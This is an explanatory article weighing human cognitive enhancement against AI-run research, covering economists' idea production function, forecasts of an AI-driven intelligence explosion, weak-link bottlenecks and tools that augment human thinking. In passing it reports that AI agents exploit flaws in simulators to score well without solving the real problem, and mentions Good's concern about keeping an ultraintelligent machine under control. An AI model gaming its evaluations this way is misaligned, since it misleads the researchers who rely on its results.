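# Human cognitive enhancement and AI-run research as routes to intellectual progress

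## What the two routes are and what counts as intellectual progress

Intellectual progress is growth in knowledge or understanding. People have so far done nearly all of the thinking behind it, and there are two broad ways to speed it up. Human cognitive enhancement is any lasting increase in what people can think, learn or understand. In AI-run research, artificial intelligence (AI) systems do most of the thinking, from hypothesis to written result. Either could produce more proofs, medicines and theories, but they could leave people in very different positions. Whether both count as intellectual progress depends on how the term is defined.

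Suppose a mathematician gives an AI system a conjecture that has been open for decades, and the system returns a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A checking program accepts every line, but no mathematician can say why the theorem holds. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) includes such a proof in a thought experiment about an oracle that answers any question correctly and explains nothing. The scenario is still hypothetical, but OpenAI's release of machine-written mathematics in October 2026, much of it with Lean proofs attached, has brought it closer to practice.

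Whether this counts as intellectual progress depends on the measure. The stock of checked results has grown by one theorem, and other proofs can now rely on it. (The checker establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement matches the original conjecture.) The ability of people has hardly changed. If the company that runs the system shut it down tomorrow, mathematicians would have one more fact to cite and no new method for finding others. The ability of people with tools is a third measure, and it has grown, because a mathematician with the system can settle questions that were out of reach last year, for as long as the system stays available. Most disputes about the two routes depend on which of these measures a person has in mind.

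Human enhancement comes in two kinds. Tool-based augmentation uses external tools, including AI, to help a person do and understand more. Biological and neural enhancement changes the person, by altering genes or the brain or by connecting devices to the brain. People who want the second kind on a large scale often use the term human intelligence amplification (HIA) for enhancement strong enough to produce many people far more able than today's most able.

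Tool-based augmentation and AI-run research differ in who does the thinking, so the same software can be used for either. A student who questions an AI system about a lemma until she can prove variants of it alone has gained an ability. If she asks for the finished proof and pastes it into her paper, that is AI-run research on a small scale.

### Knowledge or understanding

Philosophers of science were debating what counts as progress well before either route was practical. Alexander Bird's 2007 paper *What Is Scientific Progress?* defended the view that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. Finnur Dellsén answered in 2016 that progress consists in increased understanding, by which he meant that scientists come to grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world. Heidari and Mohseni side with Dellsén and use testimony to explain the difference, since a person can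 know something because a reliable source said so but can understand it only by grasping how it works.

On Bird's account, the unexplained proof was progress as soon as the result was established, because mathematicians now know a theorem they did not know before and have good reason to trust the checker that verified it. Dellsén's account implies that very little progress has been made so far. Heidari and Mohseni call such a result potential progress, which becomes actual once members of the community can explain it, criticise it and build on it. Even a mathematician who works through the proof line by line may learn that the theorem is true without learning why.

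The accounts also disagree in the other direction. When somebody finds a short, illuminating proof of a theorem that everyone already accepted, the number of known theorems stays the same, so by a strict count there is almost no progress. Dellsén's account explains why mathematicians still prize such proofs and may teach from them for generations.

The words "or predict" are a weakness in the understanding account. A biologist who uses an AI system to predict a protein's shape can predict more than she could before, so her understanding might seem to have grown even if she has no idea how the system works. The natural reply is that Dellsén requires a grasp of *how* to predict, and reading an answer off a screen falls short of that. But this reply makes whether her understanding has grown a matter of degree, because scientists rely on instruments and software that they only partly understand,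 and nobody concludes that they understand nothing.

Mathematicians faced a milder version of this in 1977, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof relied on a computer to check more cases than any person could, and mathematicians argued over whether the two had proved the theorem or merely shown it to be true. According to Heidari and Mohseni, mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed the overall strategy and could follow both it and the checking program. An AI-generated proof may come with no strategy that any human has understood, so the precedent is less reassuring than it looks.

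### The idea production function

The philosophical accounts say what to count. Economists have a way of writing down how fast the count rises, which they call the idea production function. In words, the growth rate of knowledge depends on how much research effort goes in and on how much knowledge there is already. In symbols:

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is knowledge so far, and R is research effort, the total thinking applied to research, measured in equivalent human researchers. θ is a constant that sets the scale. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey from the research group Epoch AI, calls this equation the Jones law of motion, after the economist Charles Jones.

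λ (lambda) measures what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ equals 1, twice the effort produces twice the rate of progress. If it is below 1, the gain is smaller, mainly because people duplicate one another's work without knowing it, an effect that economists call "stepping on toes". MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a value of 0.75. At that value a hundredfold rise in effort within a year speeds research up only about thirtyfold.

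β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. Researchers tend to pick the easy ideas first, so each further percentage gain costs more than the last. The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They divided the growth rate of productivity in the United States by the number of researchers that the country's spending on research could hire at the going wage. Since the 1930s that number has risen 23-fold, while productivity growth itself has fallen by almost half. Growth per researcher has therefore fallen by a factor of 41.

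Bloom and his co-authors also measured research productivity for single products, because national figures could mislead if a growing economy spreads its researchers over more and more products. The density of transistors on a computer chip has grown by about 35% a year since 1971, a regularity known as Moore's Law, but keeping up that pace now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found research productivity falling by about 5% a year in crop yields, and at a similar rate in the treatment of cancer and heart disease.

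The exponents have a consequence that matters for comparing the two routes. If knowledge is to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant, so R^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. It follows that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R.

With λ at 0.75, MacAskill and Moorhouse take β to be 2.4, following Bloom and his co-authors. At these values, if research effort grows by 4% a year, productivity grows by 1.25% a year, roughly its rate over the past century. Steady progress has needed a steadily growing research workforce. If the workforce stayed constant, knowledge would keep accumulating, but more and more slowly.

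If research effort doubled once, overnight, on top of that 4% trend, growth would jump from 1.25% to about 2.1% a year, then fall back to 1.25% as the easier ideas ran out. Knowledge would end up about 24% higher than it would otherwise have been, a lead of about seventeen years. That is a large gain, but keeping growth above 1.25% would require research effort to keep growing faster than 4% a year.

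These figures are less certain than their decimal places suggest. The data do not separate the exponents well. If λ is 1 instead of 0.75, the estimate of β moves from 2.4 to 3.1, and the ratio of λ to β barely changes. Bloom and colleagues prefer λ = 1 as their benchmark, partly because weighting researchers by their wages already allows for less talented recruits, and they note that economists have no agreed value for λ. Erdil and colleagues report that in many attempts to fit the equation, no available measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming λ is zero, which would mean that effort makes no difference. Hardly anyone believes that, but the result shows how poorly economists can measure research inputs. It is a reason to use the equation for directions and rough sizes and to be wary of precise forecasts.

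In this literature, A usually stands for economic productivity, the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Bloom and his co-authors concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" A later paper takes the rival reading as its title, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Either way, a proof that nobody can explain adds to productivity only if somebody finds a use for it. A follower of Bird could let A stand for everything that science has established, in which case the proof would count immediately, while a follower of Dellsén could let A stand for what people understand, in which case it would count only once somebody had made sense of it.

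### Where each route enters

Both routes work through R. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat human research effort as the number of researchers times their average productivity, and they measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to make an equal contribution. Total effort is then

R = (researchers × output per researcher) + AI effort.

Human enhancement raises output per researcher, as a better tool does and a better brain would. AI-run research leaves human researchers' output unchanged and adds the output of AI systems to it.

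By the arithmetic above, AI-run research is appealing because its term can keep growing for as long as companies build more computers and better models. Enhancement looks more like the overnight doubling, unless people can repeat it many times, but a single step could be very large. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, although people differ only modestly in brain size and years of schooling. That spread is a large part of the reason to hope for much from HIA.

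λ may also differ between the routes, and here the considerations pull in opposite directions. The economists Ekerdt and Wu, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, argue that about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers is really a fall in average talent, because the ablest people go into research first. AI systems would not suffer from that, so their λ might be closer to 1. On the other hand, Heidari and Mohseni warn that scientists who all turn to one AI system for their research questions will end up studying a narrower set of them. A million copies of one model might step on one another's toes rather badly. Making existing researchers more able could avoid some of the problem, since it adds thinking without adding people who might unknowingly repeat each other's work. Nobody has measured λ for either route.

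The biggest assumption is in the plus sign, which means that AI effort can replace human effort at every step of research. If some step still needs a person or a slow experiment, that step becomes a bottleneck, which cannot be sped up and so limits the speed of the whole process. Adding more AI effort elsewhere would then achieve less and less.

### From Good to Vinge

The contrast between the routes is older than modern AI. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", which could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make,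 provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In terms of the equation, Good's idea is that AI effort produces knowledge about how to build AI, and that knowledge increases AI effort.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anyone's tool. Vinge listed several ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become intelligent by themselves, or large networks and their users might become intelligent together. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human intellect directly.

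Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification and treated it as a separate route from AI. The computing pioneers J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart had argued for something similar in the early 1960s, but Vinge was looking further ahead, to minds beyond the human range. He thought amplification was probably the easier route, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. It was also already happening, mostly unnoticed. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, though this guess doesn't cover how the same person would do without the workstation. His proposals included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, decision software that both guides its user and takes guidance from them, and direct links to the nervous system. The first two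 would now be classed as tool-based augmentation and the last as neural enhancement.

He had hoped that amplification would turn out to be clearly safer than AI, but he admitted that he could not show it was. He thought amplified individuals might form a sinister elite. Humans have also evolved over millions of years to compete with one another, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified human one. He still did not want less money for AI research, because he expected each field to help the other.

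Four views of the choice have since formed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to do most research themselves, and think this will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Others, closer to Licklider and Engelbart, hold that AI should help people think better, not do their thinking for them. Advocates of HIA want to raise human intelligence before AI advances much further. Heidari and Mohseni hold that research must stay answerable to human understanding, whether people or AI systems produce the results. These views overlap, because a forecast about what AI will do is compatible with several opinions about what people should do. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for instance, urge early work on AI tools that help people reason and make decisions.

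## The view that AI will do most of the research itself

People who expect AI systems to do most research argue mainly from growth rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the fullest case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). They claim that once AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that research requires, the world will probably see a century's worth of technological progress, measured at the average pace of the last hundred years, in ten years or less. That period would begin soon after "parity", the point when AI systems match human researchers as a whole. They expect parity within two decades and perhaps much sooner.

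To illustrate the pace, they imagine history from 1925 onward running ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. They do not claim that such a pace would be an improvement, and they worry that people would not make decisions fast enough to keep up.

### Two growth rates

Human research effort grows slowly. Bloom and his co-authors estimate that it grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round to 4%. This rate may fall, since the world's population now grows by only about 1% a year.

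Their figure for AI combines two trends. The first is the falling cost of running a model of a given ability. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (pieces of text, each roughly a word long) from GPT-3.5, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04, a fall of about tenfold a year. The second is the stock of computers that run AI systems, which grows about 2.5 times a year. If companies used both trends only to run more copies at the same ability, the number of copies would grow 10 × 2.5 = 25 times a year. Improvements that developers make after a model's main training might raise the figure to 75, and companies could also choose to run smarter copies.

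The tenfold fall in cost is the weaker of the two inputs because it rests on only a few prices. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore add a theoretical argument that doubling the effective computing power used in training very roughly halves the cost of running a model. That computing power is growing more than tenfold a year. But one of their notes gives a less generous rule for language models, under which halving the running cost takes four times as much effective computing power in training. By that rule, a tenfold rise makes models only about three times cheaper to run, and AI research effort grows about eightfold a year. That is still far enough above 4% for the argument to hold.

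A 25-fold increase each year is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the growth rate of human research effort. If AI effort started at a thousandth of human effort, it would match human effort in a little over two years. A year later, people would supply only 4% of all research effort. From then on, total effort would grow at almost the same rate as AI effort.

The claim that AI will reach parity with humans needs separate support, for which MacAskill and Moorhouse cite rising test scores and the length of the machine-learning tasks that AI systems can complete, which had been doubling about every seven months. They acknowledge that tests present tidy problems with quick feedback. They also see no reason for progress to stop at the human level, because an AI system could spend the equivalent of a million years studying an area of mathematics that people discovered five years ago.

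### Why a century in a decade needs about 600 times the effort

In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate how much extra effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. They use the idea production function, in which growth is proportional to R^λ · A^(−β), with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. A century of progress in a decade means raising productivity growth from 1.25% a year to 12.5% for ten years.

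To lift the growth rate tenfold at once, R^λ has to rise tenfold, so R has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/λ) = 10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5. Holding the rate there takes more, because people and machines are now using up the easy ideas ten times as fast. On a steady path effort and knowledge grow in proportion, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years that multiplies it by 1.4^10 ≈ 28.9. The total is

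21.5 × 28.9 ≈ 620.

The sudden jump at the start is a simplification. If effort rises smoothly instead, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that it has to double roughly every year, which is about a thousandfold increase over the decade.

The result is sensitive to λ, which measures how far extra researchers avoid duplicating one another. The formula gives about 290 with λ at 1, about 2,900 with λ at 0.5, and about 290,000 with λ at 0.25. Changing β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, has no effect when the target is a century's worth of ordinary growth, because a higher β also slows that growth. If the target instead stays at 12.5% a year while β rises from 2.4 to 3.1, effort has to grow by 52% a year, and the total more than doubles to about 1,400.

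MacAskill and Moorhouse then compare this requirement with two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative one, limits on electricity have stopped training runs from growing, and AI systems do not speed up their own improvement. In the aggressive one, training runs can still grow, and AI systems speed up their own improvement.

| Yearly growth after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
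|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computing power for running AI | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort over ten years | about 10^7 | about 10^14 |

Even the conservative scenario's figure, ten million, is far above a thousand, and by the paper's calculation it yields more than three hundred years' worth of progress in the decade. (Solving the equation in continuous time gives closer to 280 years, which doesn't affect the argument.) A later passage gives the low end as ten billion, but the table supports only ten million.

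The margin can absorb quite large errors in the inputs. But if λ is 0.25, with β adjusted to fit past growth, the conservative scenario yields roughly ninety years' worth of progress, just short of the claim. Erdil and his colleagues found that the data often cannot rule out values of λ that low. The forecast is therefore more robust to errors about computers than to errors about how well research divides among many workers.

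### The software feedback loop

The aggressive scenario depends on a software feedback loop. AI systems find better algorithms, which let the same computers run more or smarter AI systems, and those look for still better algorithms. This is Good's intelligence explosion with the hardware held fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether the loop could continue without new chips. Sceptics expect the loop to stall because designing and making better chips is slow physical work.

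Most inventions help their own inventors a little without setting off an explosion of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier. It saved researchers trips to the library, including the Xerox researchers designing the next photocopier, but the effect was tiny and died out almost at once. The gains from AI research could also die out if the first generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the second, the second improved the third by only a factor of 1.5, and so on. The feedback loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance, many times in a row.

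The idea production function shows where this condition comes from. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software. On fixed hardware, research effort is proportional to A, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Economists usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, so the threshold is r = 1. If λ is 0.75, each doubling of A takes about 8% less time than the one before when r is 1.2, and about 14% more when r is 0.8. For the economy as a whole r is only about 0.3, so the loop can speed up growth only if research on software is much more productive than research on most of what economies produce.

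Automated AI research and development (R&D) may well speed itself up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies with a stake in the answer. They cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

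A newer analysis, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is less encouraging. It separates the returns to making AI systems more efficient from the returns to making them more capable, and finds that both must exceed 1 for the loop to accelerate. The best estimate for the smaller return is 1.07. When uncertainty in the inputs is included, 49% of simulated cases are above the threshold. This is close to the estimate MacAskill and Moorhouse gave more than a year earlier, in 2025, when they called the chance of an accelerating loop roughly even.

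It is also hard to estimate r from past data because AI companies were adding researchers and computers at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore measures research effort as a weighted average of people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems on research tasks. It cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its R&D computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A loop on fixed hardware would add AI researchers, but they would all have to share the same computers. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that the loop probably could not accelerate if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies has the data to determine whether experiments have to grow that way.

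Some of the other estimates from 2025 have also changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that training algorithms improved threefold a year, and added another threefold for later enhancements, based on an informal guess by Anthropic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports an estimate of tenfold a year overall, close to the ninefold those figures imply, but warns that data on models since 2024 are poor. The timetable has shortened too, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI systems to handle many month-long tasks between 2028 and 2031, whereas Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which systems complete AI research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues also judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion.

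### Weak links

So far this section has covered only the thinking that goes into research, but researchers also grow cells, build telescopes and wait for patients to recover. The economist Charles Jones is the best-known exponent of the view that these steps, which he calls weak links, will hold back research as a whole.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write total output Y in terms of the output Y_i of each separate task:

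Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They set it below 1, so that every task is essential. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then negative, and when a task's output becomes infinite, its term in the sum shrinks to zero. If every task but one has infinite output, total output equals the output of the one that is left.

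For example, suppose a research project takes ten months. Eight months go to steps that AI makes 100 times faster, such as reading, planning and analysis, and two go to steps that AI doesn't speed up. With AI, the project takes 2 + 0.08 = 2.08 months, so it runs 10/2.08 ≈ 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only 5 times faster. With the 100-fold speedup, the project could run ten times faster only if the unchanged steps took up no more than about 9% of the original time.

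MacAskill and Moorhouse anticipated this and tested it in their notes. In one version, they split research effort into thinking and physical inputs, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and held the physical inputs constant. The initial jump needed then rises from 21.5-fold to about 80-fold, and the growth needed afterwards rises from 40% to 57% a year. Together, these mean that a century of progress in a decade takes about 7,400 times more thinking. They allow for 10,000 times more, and even their conservative scenario supplies a thousand times that.

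But they use a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which σ equals 1, so enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. With the same 80/20 split as in the example, a hundredfold gain in thinking produces a fortyfold gain overall, compared with 4.8-fold under the weak-links sum. The two sides disagree mainly about the value of σ. Forecasting more AI effort does not settle this, because if σ is below 1, the overall gain has a limit no matter how much thinking is added.

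In another note, they assume that progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, to represent experiments that researchers must run one after another. The pace of progress then reaches thirteen times today's by the end of the conservative decade, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear". The case is weaker than that figure suggests, because the pace averages only about seven times today's over the ten years, or seventy years' worth of progress. This version also leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

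Jones and Tonetti have simulated how long weak links could delay rapid growth. When they assume that automation continues as it has across American business, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These dates are very uncertain. Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, summarised an earlier presentation of their work as showing a 75-year delay. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they describe as heroic.

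*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post by Bayesian Investor, a commentator who heard Jones speak, objects that machines will take over the weak links much sooner than Jones assumes. In Jones's fastest scenario the economy is growing 13% a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. Jones's weak-links simulations are meant to temper the forecast of a century of progress in a decade, but even 13% is close to the 12.5% annual growth that the forecast requires. The 13% is for the whole economy, however, and the 12.5% is for productivity.

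Some of the dispute is about timing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Those decisions are thinking, so AI systems at parity would make them too. Jones could agree with MacAskill and Moorhouse about what happens after parity and disagree only about how long AI will take to match people at the last few kinds of thinking. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth for a decade or two. This dispute about timing does not cover the steps in research that thinking alone cannot accomplish.

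Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe many of these steps in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They work at Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems for science, so they have no obvious motive to play down what such systems can do. They expect the cost of producing a hypothesis to fall towards zero while the cost of testing it stays high. For example, computers can already predict millions of new crystal structures, but somebody has to make each material to test whether it behaves as predicted. A new drug needs up to a decade of staged trials, and the inflation-adjusted cost of developing one has doubled about every nine years, despite better computational design.

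### Three replies

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply first that overall progress is an average over fields, so the slowest fields do not determine its speed. If a fifth of research ran fifty times faster and the rest did not change, the average would still be almost eleven times today's. This is a good answer for knowledge measured as a stock of results, since a theorem counts whether or not medicine advances. It is weaker for productivity, because a sector that improves very fast can shrink as a share of the economy. Farming became vastly more productive over the past century and now makes up less than 1% of American output. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede this point in a note. A decade that produced a century's worth of mathematics but no new medicines would also be very different from the years 1925 to 2025.

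Their second reply is that AI systems could design much better experiments, and so get more discoveries from each one. If laboratories are the scarce resource, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of thought to choosing what to run in them, and people whose thinking was no longer needed could do lab work until robots replaced them. Suppose nine out of ten candidate drugs fail in trials. Perfect selection would yield ten times as many successful drugs from the same number of trials, which on its own is a tenfold speed-up. But each trial would still take as long, and the waiting adds up when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Volunteers are scarce too, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that more personalised treatments would divide patients into groups too small for a conclusive trial.

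The third reply is that simulation could replace many experiments, in fields from materials science to robotics. The best example given is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed about eighty years to match one year of its output. They add that experiments still reveal things about a protein that AlphaFold does not. Tomašev and colleagues would use simulations to filter out weak ideas before anyone pays to test the strong ones. They reject simulation as a full replacement, partly because AI agents are good at exploiting flaws in a simulator to score well without solving the real problem. A simulation is also least reliable where the theory behind it is wrong, which is where the most important discoveries tend to be.

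Together, the replies make a strong case in mathematics, computer science and other work that a computer can check. For drug development and particle physics, they support a large improvement, but not a tenfold one within ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect this unevenness, and their claim about the average depends on how much weight the fast fields get.

### What is left for human thinkers

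If this view is right, people's share of research effort shrinks even if their ability rises. Suppose that at parity some enhancement made every human researcher ten times more productive. AI growth would cancel the gain in about a year and a half in the conservative scenario, where AI effort grows fivefold a year, and in about nine months in the aggressive scenario. Even Vinge's amplified humans would soon contribute a negligible share of R if they were amplified only once.

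Weak links would change this if some of the slow steps are human thinking. In the ten-month project, making the AI steps a thousand times faster instead of a hundred raises the overall speedup from 4.8 times to just under 5. Keeping the AI steps at a hundred times faster and doubling people's speed on the other two months' work raises it to about 9.3. The longer AI systems cannot do some part of research, the more valuable it is to have people who are better at that part. Once AI systems matched people at thinking, better human thinkers would lose this advantage, and people would be left with the physical work until robots could do that too.

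## The view that AI should make people better thinkers

Licklider and Engelbart wanted to use computers to make people better thinkers decades before any machine could do research, and advocates still build on their arguments. Some physicists and chess players have since learned from results that a machine reached first.

### Licklider's partnership and Engelbart's system

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) started from a record he kept of his own work in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85% of his thinking time getting ready to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and doing routine calculations. He once spent several hours putting six experiments into comparable form, and then needed a few seconds to learn what he wanted from them. He also admitted that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical work it would take.

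Licklider studied only himself, and he knew the sample was inadequate. But if only 15% of his working time went to real thinking, a machine that did all the preparation instantly would let him do 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7 times as much real thinking in a day. Any further gain would have to come from help with the thinking itself, which he also wanted. He pictured a person working through a problem by trial and error while the computer exposed flaws in the reasoning.

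In Licklider's division of the work, people set the goals, propose hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They also handle the rare situations that no programmer foresaw. The computer turns hypotheses into models, tests them against data, runs simulations and draws the graphs. It may also do some pattern recognition, in a secondary role. Licklider contrasted this partnership with systems that engineers had meant to automate completely, in which people do whatever the engineers could not automate. A technician who loads samples for an AI-run laboratory would be doing that kind of leftover work, however advanced the laboratory was.

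In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as well as they need to, and solve it. He listed four ways a culture extends what people can do: artifacts, language (including the concepts people think with), methods, and training. Long division, for example, needs paper, a notation in which a digit's position gives its value, a procedure, and some years at school, and a person who lacks any one of these gets little from the other three.

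His best-known illustration is an architect at a screen, designing a building on a hillside with a computer he calls his "clerk". The clerk shows him the excavation from any angle and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes every design decision. As he works, he builds a linked record of his reasons, which another architect or the client can load, explore and annotate.

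Engelbart thought that intelligence was unlikely to be the limit on a person's effectiveness, because the other parts of the system had so much room for improvement. Advocates of HIA believe nearly the opposite. He also proposed to take the quickest gains first and use them in pursuing the next ones, starting with tools for computer programmers. This resembles the software feedback loop, except that people remain part of it. A single rise in output per researcher soon fades, but under Engelbart's plan each round would raise output again. He compared the possible gains to the progress in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats, but he had no measurements to show that the rounds would keep producing gains as improvements became harder to find.

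### Outsourcing a task or changing how people think

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), Nielsen and Carter extended this tradition to machine learning. They distinguish cognitive outsourcing, in which a person gives a machine a problem and gets an answer, from cognitive transformation, in which a person absorbs new operations and representations and then thinks with them. Algebra and maps transformed thinking in this way for earlier generations. Regular Photoshop users can have thoughts about layers and clone stamps that nobody could have had before Photoshop existed.

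One of their examples is a tool for designing fonts. A single letter drawn on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts learned to produce the letter from only 40 numbers, which form a vector z. To make a font bolder, the tool averages the vectors of some bold fonts, subtracts the average for some ordinary ones, and adds a portion t of the difference:

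z_new = z + t · (average of bold fonts − average of ordinary fonts).

When the tool thickens the strokes of a capital A, it also lowers the crossbar, which keeps the enclosed space at the top from filling in. Professional designers do the same to keep the letter legible. The network learned this rule from its examples without anyone programming it. Users can also create their own operations by choosing two sets of fonts that differ in some quality they care about, and with practice they may come to think about fonts in terms of such qualities.

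The essay doesn't test whether people who used the tool became better designers. Nielsen and Carter also admit that the rule about enclosed space stays hidden in the network, so a user could get good bold letters for years without noticing it. Their historical evidence is stronger. Richard Feynman's diagrams of particle interactions mystified the audience when he presented them at a workshop in 1948, while Julian Schwinger's conventional algebra won immediate acclaim. The two methods were mathematically equivalent, but physicists later found the diagrams more powerful. Nielsen and Carter infer that a representation that changes how people think will often seem strange at first. If they are right, companies that compete to make AI products as easy as possible will tend to build tools to which people outsource their thinking.

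### Physics designs that people could generalise

Mario Krenn's research group uses computers to design experiments in quantum optics, which studies the behaviour of single photons. Its early programs found arrangements of optical parts that no physicist had thought of, but people needed weeks or months to work out why the arrangements worked. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, recall that around 2019 the group realised it could not say what it meant to understand a design. It found an answer in the work of the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculations.

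The group built an algorithm, Theseus, to produce designs that meet this standard. *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues, 2020) describes how an experiment can be represented as a graph. Each point is a path that a photon can take, and each line is a source that may send a pair of photons down the two paths it joins. The line's colours give a property of the photons, such as polarisation, and its weight ω gives the strength of the source. If the physicists keep only the runs in which every path delivers one photon, the outcome depends on the ways of choosing lines so that each point is on exactly one chosen line. A person can often find these sets of lines by eye.

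Theseus starts with every possible line and adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = (1 − F) + α · Σ|ω|.

F measures how close the resulting quantum state is to the one the physicists want, and equals 1 for a perfect match. The second term penalises large weights. When F is high enough, the algorithm deletes a line and optimises again, repeating this until only a small graph remains. This pruning is practical because the method is fast. An earlier search took 150,000 hours of processor time to find a certain type of quantum gate, while Theseus found a simpler design in about a second.

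In one case the target was a state of six photons that all give the same one of three values when measured. Physicists had proved that nobody could make this state perfectly with the usual sources and no extra photons. Starting from a graph with 135 lines, Theseus found a design that can get as close to perfect as one likes. The three wanted outcomes each have strength ω and one unwanted outcome has strength ω³, so halving ω cuts the error about sixteenfold, but also cuts the rate of usable results about fourfold. Once the physicists saw that weak lines were suppressing the unwanted outcome, they could extend the method to more photons and more values without running the program again.

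This counts fully as progress on Dellsén's account, because people can explain the result and build on it. The developers were judging their own understanding, but they passed a fairly demanding test, since anyone can check whether the extended designs work. Krenn and Champion write that the group still uses the generalisations for most of its design tasks in quantum optics. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) extends the graphs to quantum measurements and communication protocols.

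The success depended on a representation that is both exact and readable, and few sciences have one. Biologists, for example, cannot read a cell's behaviour from a graph. Even in physics, a design can be very hard to understand when the algorithm supplies no reasoning with it, as *Virtual Reality for Understanding Artificial-Intelligence-driven Scientific Discovery* (2024) acknowledges.

### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

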